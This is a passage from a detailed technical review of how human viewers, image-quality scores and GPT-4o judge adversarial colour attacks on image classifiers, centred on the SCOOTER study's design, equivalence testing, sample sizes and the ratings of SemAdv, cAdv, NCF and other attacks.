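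The researchers then compared each attack's average LPIPS distance with the share of workers who noticed a difference. The correlation was 0.94, out of a maximum of 1, when they computed LPIPS with AlexNet, the 2012 classifier. They plotted the results for L2 and SSIM without stating the values, but they reported that L2 did worse than LPIPS computed with an untrained network. They also found that Lp norms gave very different distances for different kinds of attack, while LPIPS gave similar distances for attacks that were about equally visible.

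This is good evidence that LPIPS predicts average visibility better than L2 does, but weaker evidence about colour attacks in particular. The correlation is based on at most 21 averages, only three of them from ReColorAdv, so LPIPS could be inaccurate for recolouring and still correlate well with visibility overall. Averages also hide differences between photos, and predicting which of two recoloured photos people will notice is much harder than ranking attacks. Finally, strengthening any attack increases both its distance and its visibility, which is enough to produce a positive correlation for almost any sensible metric.

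The last two attacks in the table, PPGD and LPA, both search for adversarial images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. With that distance capped at 1, workers noticed LPA's changes in 45% of pairs and PPGD's in 25%. PPGD may not have used the full distance allowed, but the cap clearly did not determine how visible the changes were.

The workers' answers also cast doubt on C₂. In the test of PerC-AL, I-FGSM changed no colour value by more than 1.6 out of 255 on average. The closest match in the workers' study is noise capped at 2, which they called different in 7% of pairs, only slightly more than the 4.1% for identical pairs. Yet I-FGSM had by far the highest C₂, more than five times PerC-AL's. People might notice more with longer viewing, but the most likely explanation is that C₂ adds up tens of thousands of differences that nobody can see. When changes are this small, lowering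 C₂ further may make no visible difference.

None of these papers compares CIEDE2000 with people's judgements of recoloured photos. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include it among their metrics, Aydin and colleagues reported only LPIPS and DISTS, and Zhao, Liu and Larson did not show their images to viewers. *Measuring Perceptual Color Differences of Smartphone Photographs* notes that researchers have tested nearly all colour-difference measures on small datasets, so it is unclear how well they work on smartphone photos.

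Even if CIEDE2000 closely matched the differences people see in photos, it would not show whether a colour change looks as natural on a face as on a wall. Testing that would require pairs of recoloured photos with the same CIEDE2000 score, one with a changed wall and the other with a changed face. Viewers would see the photos one at a time and say whether each looked natural. If colour distance were an adequate substitute for viewers, both kinds of photo would get the same ratings.

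## SCOOTER: how a controlled study was designed

SCOOTER, a framework that Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues published in 2025 and later revised, is a single-image test with safeguards that most earlier studies lacked. Every participant rates real photos as well as adversarial images, several checks remove people who are colour-blind or careless, and the researchers use an equivalence test. They first tried SCOOTER on three colour attacks, SemAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool. The protocol filters out careless answers well, but its instructions make it a strict test of colour changes, and the argument for its pass mark is weak.

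### Recruitment and colour vision

SCOOTER recruits participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. For the 2024 prototype, Fazlija and colleagues chose Prolific partly because it can select people without telling them the entry conditions. If an advert asks for normal colour vision, some colour-blind people will claim to have it. SCOOTER uses Prolific's filters for colour vision and fluent English. Its advert also mentions both requirements, but this probably does little harm if only people who have already passed the filters see it.

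Participants see the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?" in the advert, so they are suspicious from the start. They must use a laptop or desktop computer, turn the screen to full brightness and switch off any blue-light filter. The filter's yellow cast could hide an attack's tint or make a real photo look altered.

The first task is a colour-vision test with five plates of coloured dots, modelled on the ones opticians use. The dots form a digit on four plates but not on the fifth, and participants must get all five right. The plate without a digit also catches people who pick a digit every time without looking.

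The first two experiments lost about 40% of the people invited:

| | SemAdv | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 128 | 95 |
| Failed the colour-vision test | 17 | 10 |
| Failed the practice pairs | 16 | 14 |
| Failed the attention checks | 5 | 4 |
| Never started, left at once or had technical problems | 16 | 6 |
| Completed the study | 74 | 61 |

Everyone who failed the colour-vision test had told Prolific that they were not colour-blind. Some may have been wrong, but many failed because they did not choose "I don't see a digit" for the empty plate. The researchers made that option more prominent after the first experiment. The failure rate then fell from 13% to 11%, too small a change to show that this helped.

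### What counts as modified

Participants then read a page of instructions with example pictures. It defined a real image as a photograph of a scene as it naturally exists, and a modified image as one edited in any way, including with an Instagram or Snapchat filter. It also stated, "Images with consistent but unusual or unnatural coloring should also be rated as 'modified'", and gave greyscale pictures as the example. Noise, dead pixels and unnaturally sharp edges also counted as modifications.

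The instructions also warn participants that the pictures date from the early 2000s, so their quality may be lower than people are used to, and that indoor lighting can turn a real photo yellow. Without these warnings, participants might mark many real photos as modified, which would narrow the gap between real and altered images and make an attack look more successful.

Under these definitions, SCOOTER tests whether people can detect editing, not whether they find the image acceptable. Someone who liked a recoloured image but suspected a filter should still rate it negatively. A viewer who had not just read a list of editing tricks would probably notice less.

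Participants next see six pairs of images, each with one real and one modified image, and pick the modified one. They need at least five right to continue. Someone who guesses has about an 11% chance of passing (7 in 64), so this step removes most people who skipped the instructions.

It also removes people who understood the instructions but are bad at spotting edits. After the first experiment, the researchers dropped practice images that several people had got wrong, which left 23 real and 86 modified ones to draw from. The failure rate still rose, from 12.5% of those invited in the first experiment to 14.7% in the second. The remaining participants are therefore probably a little better at spotting edits than the average Prolific user, which makes the test slightly harder for an attack to pass.

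### Rating 106 images

The main task has 50 real photos, 50 adversarial images from one attack and 6 attention checks, in random order. Participants rate each image as definitely modified (−2), probably modified (−1), unsure (0), probably real (+1) or definitely real (+2). SCOOTER excludes anyone who fails two or more attention checks. The instructions do not mention that half the images are altered, so participants have no reason to aim for a particular number of "modified" ratings.

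Participants see one image at a time but can go back and change earlier ratings. They would rarely be able to compare an altered image with its original. If the researchers drew the real and altered images independently, participants would see both versions of less than one photo on average.

A leaderboard rewards accuracy. A rating counts as correct if it falls on the right side of the scale, so for an altered image "probably modified" scores as much as "definitely modified", while "unsure" scores nothing. This gives participants a reason to look carefully, but also a reason to guess rather than admit doubt.

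In the three colour experiments, people took 18 to 19 minutes on average and spent about six seconds on each image, twice as long as the workers in cAdv's own study had for each pair. The recommended pay is £9 an hour, or £2.70 for 18 minutes. People receive £0.10 if they fail the colour-vision test, £0.90 if they fail the practice pairs and £1.73 if they fail the attention checks. Paying for partial work is fairer than paying nothing, and the lower rate for inattention gives people a reason to concentrate.

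The 2024 prototype had the same plates, practice pairs and number of images, but Fazlija and colleagues expected the whole study to take 13 minutes and offered £7.60 an hour. The later version also replaced the prototype's slider with five options, which record less detail, and reversed the scale, so a high score now means that an image looks real.

### Choosing 2,966 clean photos

The real photos set the baseline, so they need as much care as the altered ones. The researchers started with 50,000 photos from ImageNet and kept the 39,394 that showed exactly one of ImageNet's object types. A photo of skis on a mountain, for example, would be unsuitable because ImageNet has labels for both "ski" and "alp". A classifier that switched from one to the other would still be right, so the altered photo would not be an adversarial image.

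Next, SCOOTER selected up to five photos from each category, choosing those that the victim model classified correctly with the most confidence. This gave 4,951 photos. Photos that the model classified wrongly or with little confidence would have been too easy to attack. The victim model was a version of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, that its developers had trained on noisy adversarial images to make it resist them. An attack therefore has to make larger changes to fool it than to fool an ordinary ResNet-50.

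Finally, the researchers inspected the photos by hand and aimed to keep three per category. They removed collages, computer-generated scenes, and photos with watermarks, coloured borders, filters or visible noise. A viewer who marked a watermarked photo as modified would be following SCOOTER's instructions correctly, but the analysis would count the answer as a mistake about a real photo. Many such photos would lower the average for real photos and make an attack look more successful.

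Only 447 of the 1,000 categories had three usable photos at the top of the list. Another 21 just needed small watermarks cropped out, and for 459 the researchers used the fourth or fifth choice. They had to search further for the other 73. They dropped the "website" category because its pictures are screenshots, and found no usable photo for four others. This left 2,966 photos.

Most researchers in the field use a set of photos from a 2017 competition. Using it would have been less work, but some photos in the set have tints, artificial backgrounds or watermarks, and all have been converted to a standard size. SCOOTER's photos keep their original dimensions, except for the cropped ones.

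One remaining weakness is that the altered images come only from photos on which the attack succeeded, while the real ones apparently come from the whole set. If an attack worked best on dim indoor scenes, which people may find suspicious even unaltered, part of the gap in ratings would come from the choice of photos. The researchers have published the ratings for each image, so anyone could check this by comparing the ratings of altered images with those of their originals.

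### Why finding no difference is not enough

Most statistical tests are designed to detect a difference. They assume that two averages are equal and calculate a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one under that assumption. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05.

An attack's inventor wants to show the opposite, that viewers rate altered and real images alike. A p-value above 0.05 from an ordinary test doesn't establish this. A study with four inattentive participants would produce that result for almost any attack, because its averages would be too uncertain to show anything. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) warns biologists that an ordinary p-value can count against the assumption of equality but never in its favour.

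No test can show that two averages are exactly equal, so researchers have to choose a margin and test whether the difference is smaller than that. SCOOTER's margin is 0.2 points on the scale from −2 to +2.

### Two one-sided tests

Let D be the average rating of real photos minus the average rating of altered images, and SE the standard error of D. The equivalence test consists of two tests, one for each end of the permitted range:

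t_L = (D + 0.2) / SE

t_U = (D − 0.2) / SE

With a large sample, the first has to be above 1.645 and the second below −1.645. The first result rules out that viewers rate altered images more than 0.2 points higher than real ones, and the second rules out that they rate them more than 0.2 points lower. The attack passes only if both tests succeed. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, gives an equivalent rule that is easier to picture: the 90% confidence interval around D must lie entirely within the margin.

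Three invented studies show how this differs from an ordinary test:

| | Small study | Large study | Large study of a worse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for real photos | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average for altered images | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Standard error | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| p-value of an ordinary test | 0.21 | 0.012 | below 0.001 |
| p-value of the lower test | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
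| p-value of the upper test | 0.11 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| 90% interval for D | −0.03 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Passes the equivalence test | no | yes | no |

The small and large studies found the same averages. An ordinary test finds a significant difference only in the large study, and an author might mistakenly report the small study's result as a success. The equivalence test gives more sensible answers. The small study is too imprecise to rule out a gap of 0.23, while the large one shows that a gap exists but is smaller than the margin.

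SCOOTER's guidelines wrongly treat a failed upper test as showing that viewers rated real photos higher by more than the margin. The small study above failed the upper test even though its data fit a gap of zero quite well. To show that a gap exceeds 0.2, researchers have to run the upper test in the opposite direction, which *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls a minimum effect test. Its p-value is 1 minus that of the upper test, so it would be 0.89 for the small study and 0.006 for the worse attack. The mistake doesn't affect SCOOTER's verdicts on the colour attacks, because their gaps were about two points or more.

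### Allowing for differences between viewers

Fifty people who each rate 100 images produce 5,000 ratings, but these are not 5,000 independent opinions. A suspicious person marks everything down and a trusting one marks everything up. SCOOTER therefore estimates D with a mixed-effects model, which gives each viewer a personal adjustment. In its simplest form, the model is

rating = m − D·x + v + e

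Here m is the average rating for real photos, x is 1 for an altered image and 0 for a real one, v is how far this viewer tends to rate above or below the others, and e is the remainder. Such models can also account for pictures that look odd to everyone and for viewers who are unusually good at telling altered images from real ones. *Equivalence testing*, a chapter in an online statistics textbook, confirms that the equivalence test works on estimates from mixed-effects models as well as simpler ones.

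Everyone also rates equal numbers of real and altered images, so if a suspicious viewer marks both kinds down by half a point, the gap between the two ratings stays the same.

### Why 50 participants

Fazlija and colleagues originally planned a much larger study, with ten ratings for each of 3,000 real and 3,000 altered images. This required 600 participants per attack, and they added 90 more in case some answers were unusable. They intended to do this for three attacks and then work out how many people later studies would need. The three colour experiments they eventually ran, after a pilot with 12 people, had 74, 61 and 61 participants.

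The researchers then drew 50 million groups of 50 participants from each experiment and calculated each group's average ratings. The averages hardly varied, with a standard deviation of less than 0.04, so they concluded that 50 people were enough and used that number in later experiments.

This procedure makes the averages look more stable than they are, because the groups overlap heavily. Any two groups of 50 drawn from 61 people share at least 39 members. With only 50 people to draw from, every group would have been identical and the variation would have been zero, even though 50 new people would have given different answers.

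The size of the error is easy to calculate. When someone draws n people from a pool of N without replacement, the spread of the averages shrinks by a factor of

√(1 − n/N)

For 50 out of 61, this is √(11/61), or 0.42, and for 50 out of 74 it is 0.57. Dividing by the factor gives the spread to expect among new groups of 50. For the ratings of real photos, the results are:

| Experiment | People in the pool | Standard deviation among redrawn groups | Estimate for new groups | Largest deviation among redrawn groups | The same deviation, corrected |
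|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | 0.036 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| cAdv | 61 | 0.026 | 0.061 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Natural Color Fool | 61 | 0.028 | 0.067 | 0.15 | 0.34 |

In the uncorrected figures, cAdv's participants appear to have given noticeably more consistent averages than SemAdv's. The corrected figures are nearly equal, so most of that difference came from the size of the pool.

Fifty people still seem to be enough for the main test. Across SCOOTER's first six experiments, individual ratings of real photos had a standard deviation of about 1.3. If an attack's images looked exactly like real photos, each viewer's general suspicion would affect both kinds equally. With 2,500 ratings of each kind, the standard error of D would then be about √(2 × 1.3²/2,500), or 0.037. The attack would almost certainly pass, because it would fail only if D were more than about 0.14 from zero, which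 is nearly four standard errors. An attack with a true gap of 0.1 would pass about 85% of the time.

The smaller sample is less useful for judging individual images. In the Natural Color Fool experiment, the 1,839 altered images received 3,050 ratings, an average of fewer than two each, compared with ten in the original plan. A single rating is weak evidence of whether people in general would find that image odd.

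### Where the margin of 0.2 comes from

The researchers took the margin from the same 50 million draws. In the SemAdv experiment, real photos had an average rating of 0.921, and the averages of the redrawn groups ranged from 0.748 to 1.114. The largest deviation was 0.193, which they rounded to 0.2. They reasoned that an attack should not be marked down for a gap no larger than the normal fluctuation in ratings of real photos.

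The overlap between groups matters more here. With the correction in the table, the same reasoning gives a margin of about 0.34. The result also depends on how many groups the computer drew, since more draws produce more extreme values. A thousand draws would have given a largest deviation of roughly 0.12, and there is no reason based on human vision to choose 50 million draws.

A more basic problem is that the fluctuation measures how much one average varies between groups of people, while the equivalence test compares two averages from the same people. An unusually trusting group would raise both averages and might not change the gap between them.

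*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) instead bases the margin on the smallest effect of interest. For example, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*, researchers who measure back pain on a 100-millimetre line treat 9 millimetres as the smallest important difference, because that is the point at which patients begin to say they feel slightly better. For adversarial images, researchers could look for the drop in ratings at which people begin to question or report a picture. SCOOTER does not link its ratings to what people would do.

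Even so, 0.2 is not an absurd choice. A gap of that size would arise if viewers rated one altered image in five one point lower than a real photo. It would also arise if about one altered image in 15 were so bad that everyone called it definitely modified, while the rest looked completely real. The second case would matter mainly to an attacker who releases images without checking them.

Researchers should also fix the margin before they see the data, so that they cannot pick one that gives the answer they want. SCOOTER judged the three colour attacks against a margin derived from the same experiments. This made no practical difference, because the gaps were roughly 10 to 14 times the margin, and the attacks would also have failed with a margin of 0.34.

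### Looser screening and stricter filters

The practice pairs favour people who are good at spotting edits, so the researchers tested a looser requirement. In the cAdv experiment, they let seven people who got only four of the six pairs right do the main task, but left them out of the main results. Including them raised the average for altered images by 0.024 and lowered the average for real photos by 0.029.

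The change was small mainly because seven people are a small part of 68. Working backwards from the averages gives a gap between real and altered images of about 2.1 points for these seven and 2.6 for the other 61. The seven were clearly worse at the task but still had little trouble telling the two kinds of image apart. Looser screening would therefore make an attack look somewhat better, but not nearly enough for cAdv to pass. The check doesn't cover people who got three or fewer pairs right.

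The researchers also tried stricter filters for inattention in the three colour experiments. They looked for people who answered unusually fast, gave the same answer many times in a row, or had unusually low or high variation in their answers. They excluded people who showed several of these signs, and tried many combinations of limits. The average changed by at most about 0.015 points for altered images and about 0.04 points for real photos.

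The participants who remained after stricter filtering were slightly better at recognising altered images and slightly worse at recognising real ones, so the filters seem to have selected suspicious people as much as attentive ones. Speed is a particularly doubtful sign of carelessness here because faster participants tended to do better. The researchers decided against the combined filters and suggest removing only extreme cases in future studies, such as people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image or give the same answer at least 11 times in a row.

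## SCOOTER: how viewers rated three colour attacks

In SCOOTER's first three experiments, viewers easily told altered images from real photos. On average they rated real photos as probably real, SemAdv's images as probably modified, and images from cAdv and Natural Color Fool (NCF) as closer to definitely modified. It is unclear whether milder images would have been enough to fool a different classifier.

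### How SemAdv and NCF choose colours

SemAdv applies random shifts in hue and saturation until the classifier fails, for up to 1,000 attempts. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, and saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid colour. The hue shift can be any size from the first attempt, but the saturation shift starts at zero and its permitted range grows with each attempt.

A tan pixel (red 200, green 150, blue 100) has a saturation of 0.5. Moving its hue halfway round the wheel gives a clear blue (100, 150, 200). If the same attempt also lowers the saturation by 0.4, it gives a pale blue-grey (180, 190, 200) instead. Late attempts can therefore produce faded pictures in which even a large hue shift is hard to see.

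NCF takes its colours from photos of real scenes. According to *Natural Color Fool*, NCF's library holds 20 colour schemes for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. Software divides the photo to be altered into regions, and NCF picks a random scheme for each kind of region and blends the schemes in proportion to area. It then applies a single transformation to the whole photo so that its average colour and spread of colours match the blend. NCF tries 50 blends, keeps the one that works best against the classifier, and fine-tunes the transformation. It does all this ten times and keeps the most effective result.

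Because every pixel goes through the same transformation, a region does not necessarily get the colours that the library suggested for it. Suppose half of a photo is a beige wall with a b value of 10, and half is a wooden floor with a b value of 30 but otherwise the same colour. The library suggests 40 for the wall, a mustard yellow, and 10 for the floor. The photo's average b is 20 and the blend's is 25, with a spread 1.5 times as wide, so the transformation is

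new b = 25 + 1.5 × (old b − 20)

The wall stays at 10 and the floor goes to 40, so the floor gets the mustard meant for the wall. Few people would object to a mustard floor, but skin or fur could get the wrong colour in the same way.

The paper that introduced NCF describes its images as very natural but does not test them on viewers. Its evidence is example images and scores from NIMA, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a photo. NCF's images averaged 4.94 for technical quality and 4.36 for aesthetics, compared with 5.03 and 4.46 for the originals. These scores are weak support for the claim because NIMA had already given high scores to a version of ColorFool whose designers called its colours unrealistic. An appendix on how the fine-tuning step affects human perception relies on example images alone.

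### The ratings

Fazlija and colleagues obtained these average ratings, on the scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real):

| Attack | Viewers | Altered images | Real photos | Gap | Gap divided by the 0.2 margin | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 74 | −1.063 | 0.921 | 1.98 | 9.9 | 14.2% |
| cAdv | 61 | −1.674 | 0.919 | 2.59 | 13.0 | 30.8% |
| NCF | 61 | −1.687 | 1.029 | 2.72 | 13.6 | 92.2% |

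NCF's average is so low that at least 69% of viewers' answers must have been "definitely modified", the harshest rating. That minimum assumes every other answer was "probably modified", and any milder answers would raise it. The same reasoning gives at least 67% for cAdv. SemAdv's average is harder to interpret, because it could come from mild suspicion of every image or from a mixture of obviously modified images and convincing ones.

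All three attacks failed the equivalence test, which alone would not prove that a gap exists. But the p-value of the upper test was 1.000 in each case, so the p-value for the opposite claim, that the gap is larger than 0.2, is practically zero.

The other half of the test, the lower one, shows how far the results are from the margin. Its p-value for cAdv was about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰, so the gap plus 0.2 must be at least 13 standard errors above zero, and the gap itself at least 11 standard errors above the margin. The distances for SemAdv and NCF, in standard errors, are at least as large.

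The participants in SCOOTER's main experiments were fairly young, with an overall median age of 29, and South Africans were over-represented. This probably matters little to the verdict, because no age group's averages contradicted it, and men and women gave similar ratings.

### Why the simplest attack looked least modified

SemAdv, the oldest and simplest of the three attacks, did best, although Fazlija and colleagues had expected more sophisticated attacks to look more convincing. A difference in baseline does not explain its lead over cAdv, because both groups of viewers gave real photos almost the same average rating. The researchers describe SemAdv's changes as subtle and greyish, while cAdv adds distinct patches of colour and NCF often tints the whole picture strongly. In one example, NCF gave a photo of a green lizard a prominent, unrealistic red colouring.

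The greyish look may have helped SemAdv, even though the instructions listed greyscale pictures as modified. Viewers had been warned about the quality of old photos, so they may have excused faded colours more readily than a red tint.

SemAdv was also by far the weakest attack. It fooled the classifier on only 422 of the 2,966 photos, compared with about 2,735 for NCF, and viewers never saw its failed attempts. An attack that works on few photos could score well just because those photos needed little recolouring. If 422 of NCF's images had averaged −1.063, as SemAdv's did, the rest would need to average only −1.80 to produce NCF's overall score. So we can't tell from the published averages whether NCF made as many inconspicuous images as SemAdv, along with some 2,300 garish ones.

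SemAdv stops searching at the first colours that work, while NCF keeps searching for the colours that work best. NCF may therefore recolour a photo much more strongly than necessary, and a version that stopped at the first success might look better.

A fairer comparison would use only photos on which all three attacks succeeded, as the AdvCF study did with its four attacks. Someone could do this with SCOOTER's published ratings, although at most 422 photos would qualify. Until someone does, I would not conclude that random hue and saturation shifts look better than NCF's colours in general.

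The order of cAdv and NCF is even less certain. Fazlija and colleagues judge cAdv's changes slightly less noticeable because the gap between its ratings for real photos and altered images is smaller. But viewers gave the two sets of altered images almost identical ratings, and the gaps differ mainly because NCF's viewers rated real photos 0.11 points higher. That difference is only about 1.3 standard errors, based on the corrected estimates of how much such averages vary between groups.

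### Why real photos received different ratings

Fazlija and colleagues later ran the same test, with 50 viewers per attack, on four attacks that do not work mainly by recolouring. Three use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background, AdvPP sharpens edges and distorts backgrounds, and ACA produces a new picture that only loosely resembles the original. The fourth, GA-DMI-FSA, is a transfer-based attack, which designs images to fool a group of other classifiers and relies on some of those images also fooling the victim model.

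| Attack | Attack success rate | Altered images | Real photos | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.386 | 1.000 | 2.39 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.155 | 0.715 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.519 | 0.587 | 1.11 |
| GA-DMI-FSA | 3.6% | −0.518 | 0.487 | 1.01 |

None of the four passed. The two attacks that rarely worked had the smallest gaps, about 1.1 and 1.0, which are still at least five times the margin.

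GA-DMI-FSA's result also shows that passing is harder for any attack with few successes. Its two p-values imply a standard error of about 0.2 for the gap, so the 90% interval extends about 0.35 in each direction, and even a measured gap of zero would have failed. Part of this uncertainty probably comes from having only 108 images that fooled the victim model.

The average rating of real photos differed between groups of viewers much more than it should have if viewers had judged each picture on its own. It was 1.03 among NCF's viewers but 0.49 among GA-DMI-FSA's, although both groups saw random selections from the same 2,966 photos. The difference of 0.54 is 2.7 times the equivalence margin and about six standard errors, assuming that ratings varied between people as much as in the colour experiments, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Changes to the procedure are also unlikely to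 explain it, because DiffAttack's viewers followed the same procedure as AdvPP's and ACA's and still gave real photos an average of 1.00.

The most likely cause is the altered images shown alongside the real ones. After seeing a bright red lizard, viewers have a clear idea of what "modified" means, and an ordinary photo looks clean by comparison. When the changes are subtle, viewers search every picture for faults and find some in real photos too. Viewing times support this explanation, averaging 8.3 to 8.4 seconds per image in the AdvPP and ACA experiments and 5.9 to 6.6 seconds in the experiments on DiffAttack and the colour attacks. The garish patches in the AdvCam study may also have made real photos look clean.

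This makes it risky to compare an attack's raw score with scores from other experiments. SemAdv's altered images scored slightly higher on average than ACA's (−1.06 against −1.16), but SemAdv's gap is larger because its viewers also rated real photos higher. Using a baseline from another study would be worse. Comparing GA-DMI-FSA's images with the ratings that NCF's viewers gave to real photos would produce a gap of 1.55 instead of 1.01.

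The gap only partly corrects for this. It removes any shift that affects both kinds of image equally, but viewers who had just seen NCF's images might be more lenient towards subtle changes than towards obvious ones. Nobody has tested this with SCOOTER, because each participant saw images from only one attack. If participants saw several attacks in one session, they would judge them all in the same context, but the result would then depend on which attacks the researchers chose.

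### Whether the classifier forced stronger colours

SCOOTER used a noise-hardened victim model, whereas earlier papers mostly attacked ordinary classifiers. Fazlija and colleagues raise the possibility that the attacks therefore needed stronger colours than their inventors had used. They note that NCF's strong tints and cAdv's patches also appear in the original papers' example images, but less prominently. They suggest that the inventors may instead have picked flattering examples.

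SemAdv and cAdv worked less well in SCOOTER than in *Natural Color Fool*, which tested them on six ordinary classifiers. SemAdv's success rate fell from between 78% and 98% to 14.2%, and cAdv's fell from nearly 100% to 30.8%. Part of the drop arises because the earlier figures include the 11% to 19% of photos that the classifiers got wrong even before the attack. NCF's rate hardly changed, from between 84% and 94% in its own paper to 92.2% in SCOOTER.

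To answer the objection, Fazlija and colleagues tested SCOOTER's altered images on four ordinary classifiers, including a standard ResNet-50. They counted how many of the four each image fooled and compared that number with its average viewer rating. The rank correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, were 0.06 for SemAdv, 0.08 for cAdv and −0.03 for NCF. The researchers conclude that how modified an image looks is not specific to the hardened model.

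I don't think this answers the objection. Every image in the analysis had fooled the hardened model. Whether it also fools an ordinary classifier doesn't show how much milder it could have been if it had needed to fool only the ordinary one. No viewer rated images from any of the three colour attacks on an ordinary classifier. GA-DMI-FSA is the closest to such a test, because it did not tune its images to the hardened model, but viewers still saw only the 108 images that fooled that model.

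The correlations are weak evidence in any case. For SemAdv, 92% of the images fooled none of the four classifiers, which leaves very little variation to correlate with the ratings. NCF's images received fewer than two ratings each on average, so the ratings of individual images are noisy, which pushes the correlation towards zero.

Other papers contain better evidence that hardening a classifier against noise does little to protect it from colour changes. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 and a noise-hardened one with several simple changes. Hue shifts fooled the hardened model on 39.9% of the photos it had labelled correctly before the attack, and the ordinary model on 34.3%. Saturation shifts fooled them on 6.7% and 4.9%, so the hardened model was, if anything, slightly easier to fool. Hosseini and Poovendran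 had also found almost no protection. On small photos, SemAdv cut a hardened network's accuracy to 8.4% and an ordinary one's to 5.7%.

The results in *Natural Color Fool* allow a similar check for all three of SCOOTER's colour attacks. The researchers made images to fool one ordinary classifier and then tried them on others, some of them hardened against noise. The table estimates how many of the photos that a classifier originally got right it then got wrong, on the assumption that photos it already misclassified stayed misclassified:

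| Classifier | SemAdv | cAdv | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 31% | 14% | 43% |
| Three noise-hardened classifiers | 37–38% | 17–19% | 45–50% |

The classifiers differ in more than hardening, so small gaps in how often they were fooled mean little. But the same recoloured images fooled the hardened classifiers at least as often as the ordinary one, which would be surprising if hardening made a classifier much more resistant to recolouring.

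This evidence is most convincing for SemAdv and NCF. SemAdv adjusts only two numbers and NCF applies one transformation to the whole photo, so neither can produce anything like the fine noise that hardening protects against. cAdv has much more freedom because it adjusts 50 colour hints, using the classifier's responses to decide how to change them. Against an ordinary classifier, it might find a slight change of colour that works for reasons as obscure as those behind adversarial noise. Such changes may not fool a hardened model, in which case cAdv would have to recolour more heavily. SCOOTER's rating could therefore understate how natural cAdv's images look when the attack is used as its inventors used it.

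If hardening does not explain why SemAdv's success rate fell so far, the choice of photos probably does. SCOOTER favoured photos that the victim model recognised with the most confidence. Other classifiers found them easy too, and the four ordinary ones labelled about 99% of the originals correctly. An attack may need stronger colours to change any classifier's answer on such photos. The objection then still applies in a different form, because photos that are harder to recognise might have needed less recolouring.

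Testing all three colour attacks directly on an ordinary classifier would be fairly cheap. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost of new ratings at about $293 per attack, so three would cost about $880, plus the computing time to make the images. Including some photos that are harder for classifiers would test both explanations at once.

I expect the gaps would shrink, especially for cAdv, but not disappear. SemAdv would pass the equivalence test only if its gap shrank by about 90%, and cAdv and NCF would need slightly larger reductions. This is very unlikely for SemAdv, because it picks a random hue shift from the whole colour wheel on every attempt, whatever the classifier. Half of its attempts shift every hue by at least a quarter of the wheel, which is enough to turn red into yellow-green.

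## Automatic scores and GPT-4o compared with SCOOTER's ratings

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether two kinds of image-quality score or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both images and text, could replace SCOOTER's viewers more cheaply. The image-quality scores matched the viewers' ratings poorly, although the most striking mismatch is largely due to how many images each attack produced. GPT-4o matched the viewers' ratings much more closely than those scores did.

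### Scores for whole sets of images

Some scores compare one collection of images with another, instead of comparing an altered image with its original. They come from research on image generators, whose pictures have no original. A neural network first turns every picture into a long list of numbers, known as features. The best-known score, Fréchet distance, then compares the features of the two collections:

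FD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average features of each collection. C₁ and C₂ are covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula becomes (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. A low distance means the collections are alike.

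How well Fréchet distance matches human judgement depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023), over 1,000 people judged whether images were real or came from one of 41 generators. Fréchet distance computed with features from Inception, an ordinary classifier, was a poor guide to how often people were fooled, except on the simplest set of images. It did much better with features from DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled photos, so Fazlija and colleagues used DINOv2.

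They also computed two other distances between sets, and four scores based on neighbourhoods. An image's neighbourhood extends to the fifth-closest image in its own set. Precision is the share of altered images that fall in some real photo's neighbourhood, and recall is the share of real photos that fall in some altered image's neighbourhood. Coverage is the share of real photos with at least one altered image in their neighbourhood, and density reflects how many real photos' neighbourhoods the average altered image falls in. The eighth score was the average of TOPIQ, a full-reference metric. On each score, the best of the six main attacks received five points and the worst none.

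| Attack | Altered images | Fréchet distance | Distance × images, in thousands | Kernel distance | Total points | Viewers' average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 | 402 | 0.067 | 31 | −1.69 |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 933 | 0.408 | 21 | −1.39 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 1,007 | 0.235 | 11 | −1.16 |
| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 501 | 0.074 | 19 | −1.67 |
| SemAdv | 422 | 1,329 | 561 | 0.041 | 21 | −1.06 |
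| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 449 | 0.049 | 17 | −0.52 |

NCF scored the most points by a wide margin, even though viewers gave its images the lowest ratings. The rank correlation between the points and the viewers' ratings is about −0.55. Fréchet distance ranked the six attacks in exactly the reverse of the viewers' order.

### How set size decided the winner

The Fréchet distance between an attack's images and all 2,966 real photos depends partly on how many images the attack produced. AdvPP produced only 241, while NCF produced about 2,735. If an attack fooled the classifier on 241 photos without changing a pixel, the distance would be well above zero, because those photos would contain a different mix of dogs, boats and kitchens from the full set. With 2,735 unchanged photos, the two sets would be nearly identical and the distance would be close to zero.

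The covariance matrices make the problem worse. DINOv2 describes each picture with about a thousand features, but 241 pictures can differ in at most 240 independent directions. The set's measured variance in the remaining directions is therefore zero, which adds to the distance.

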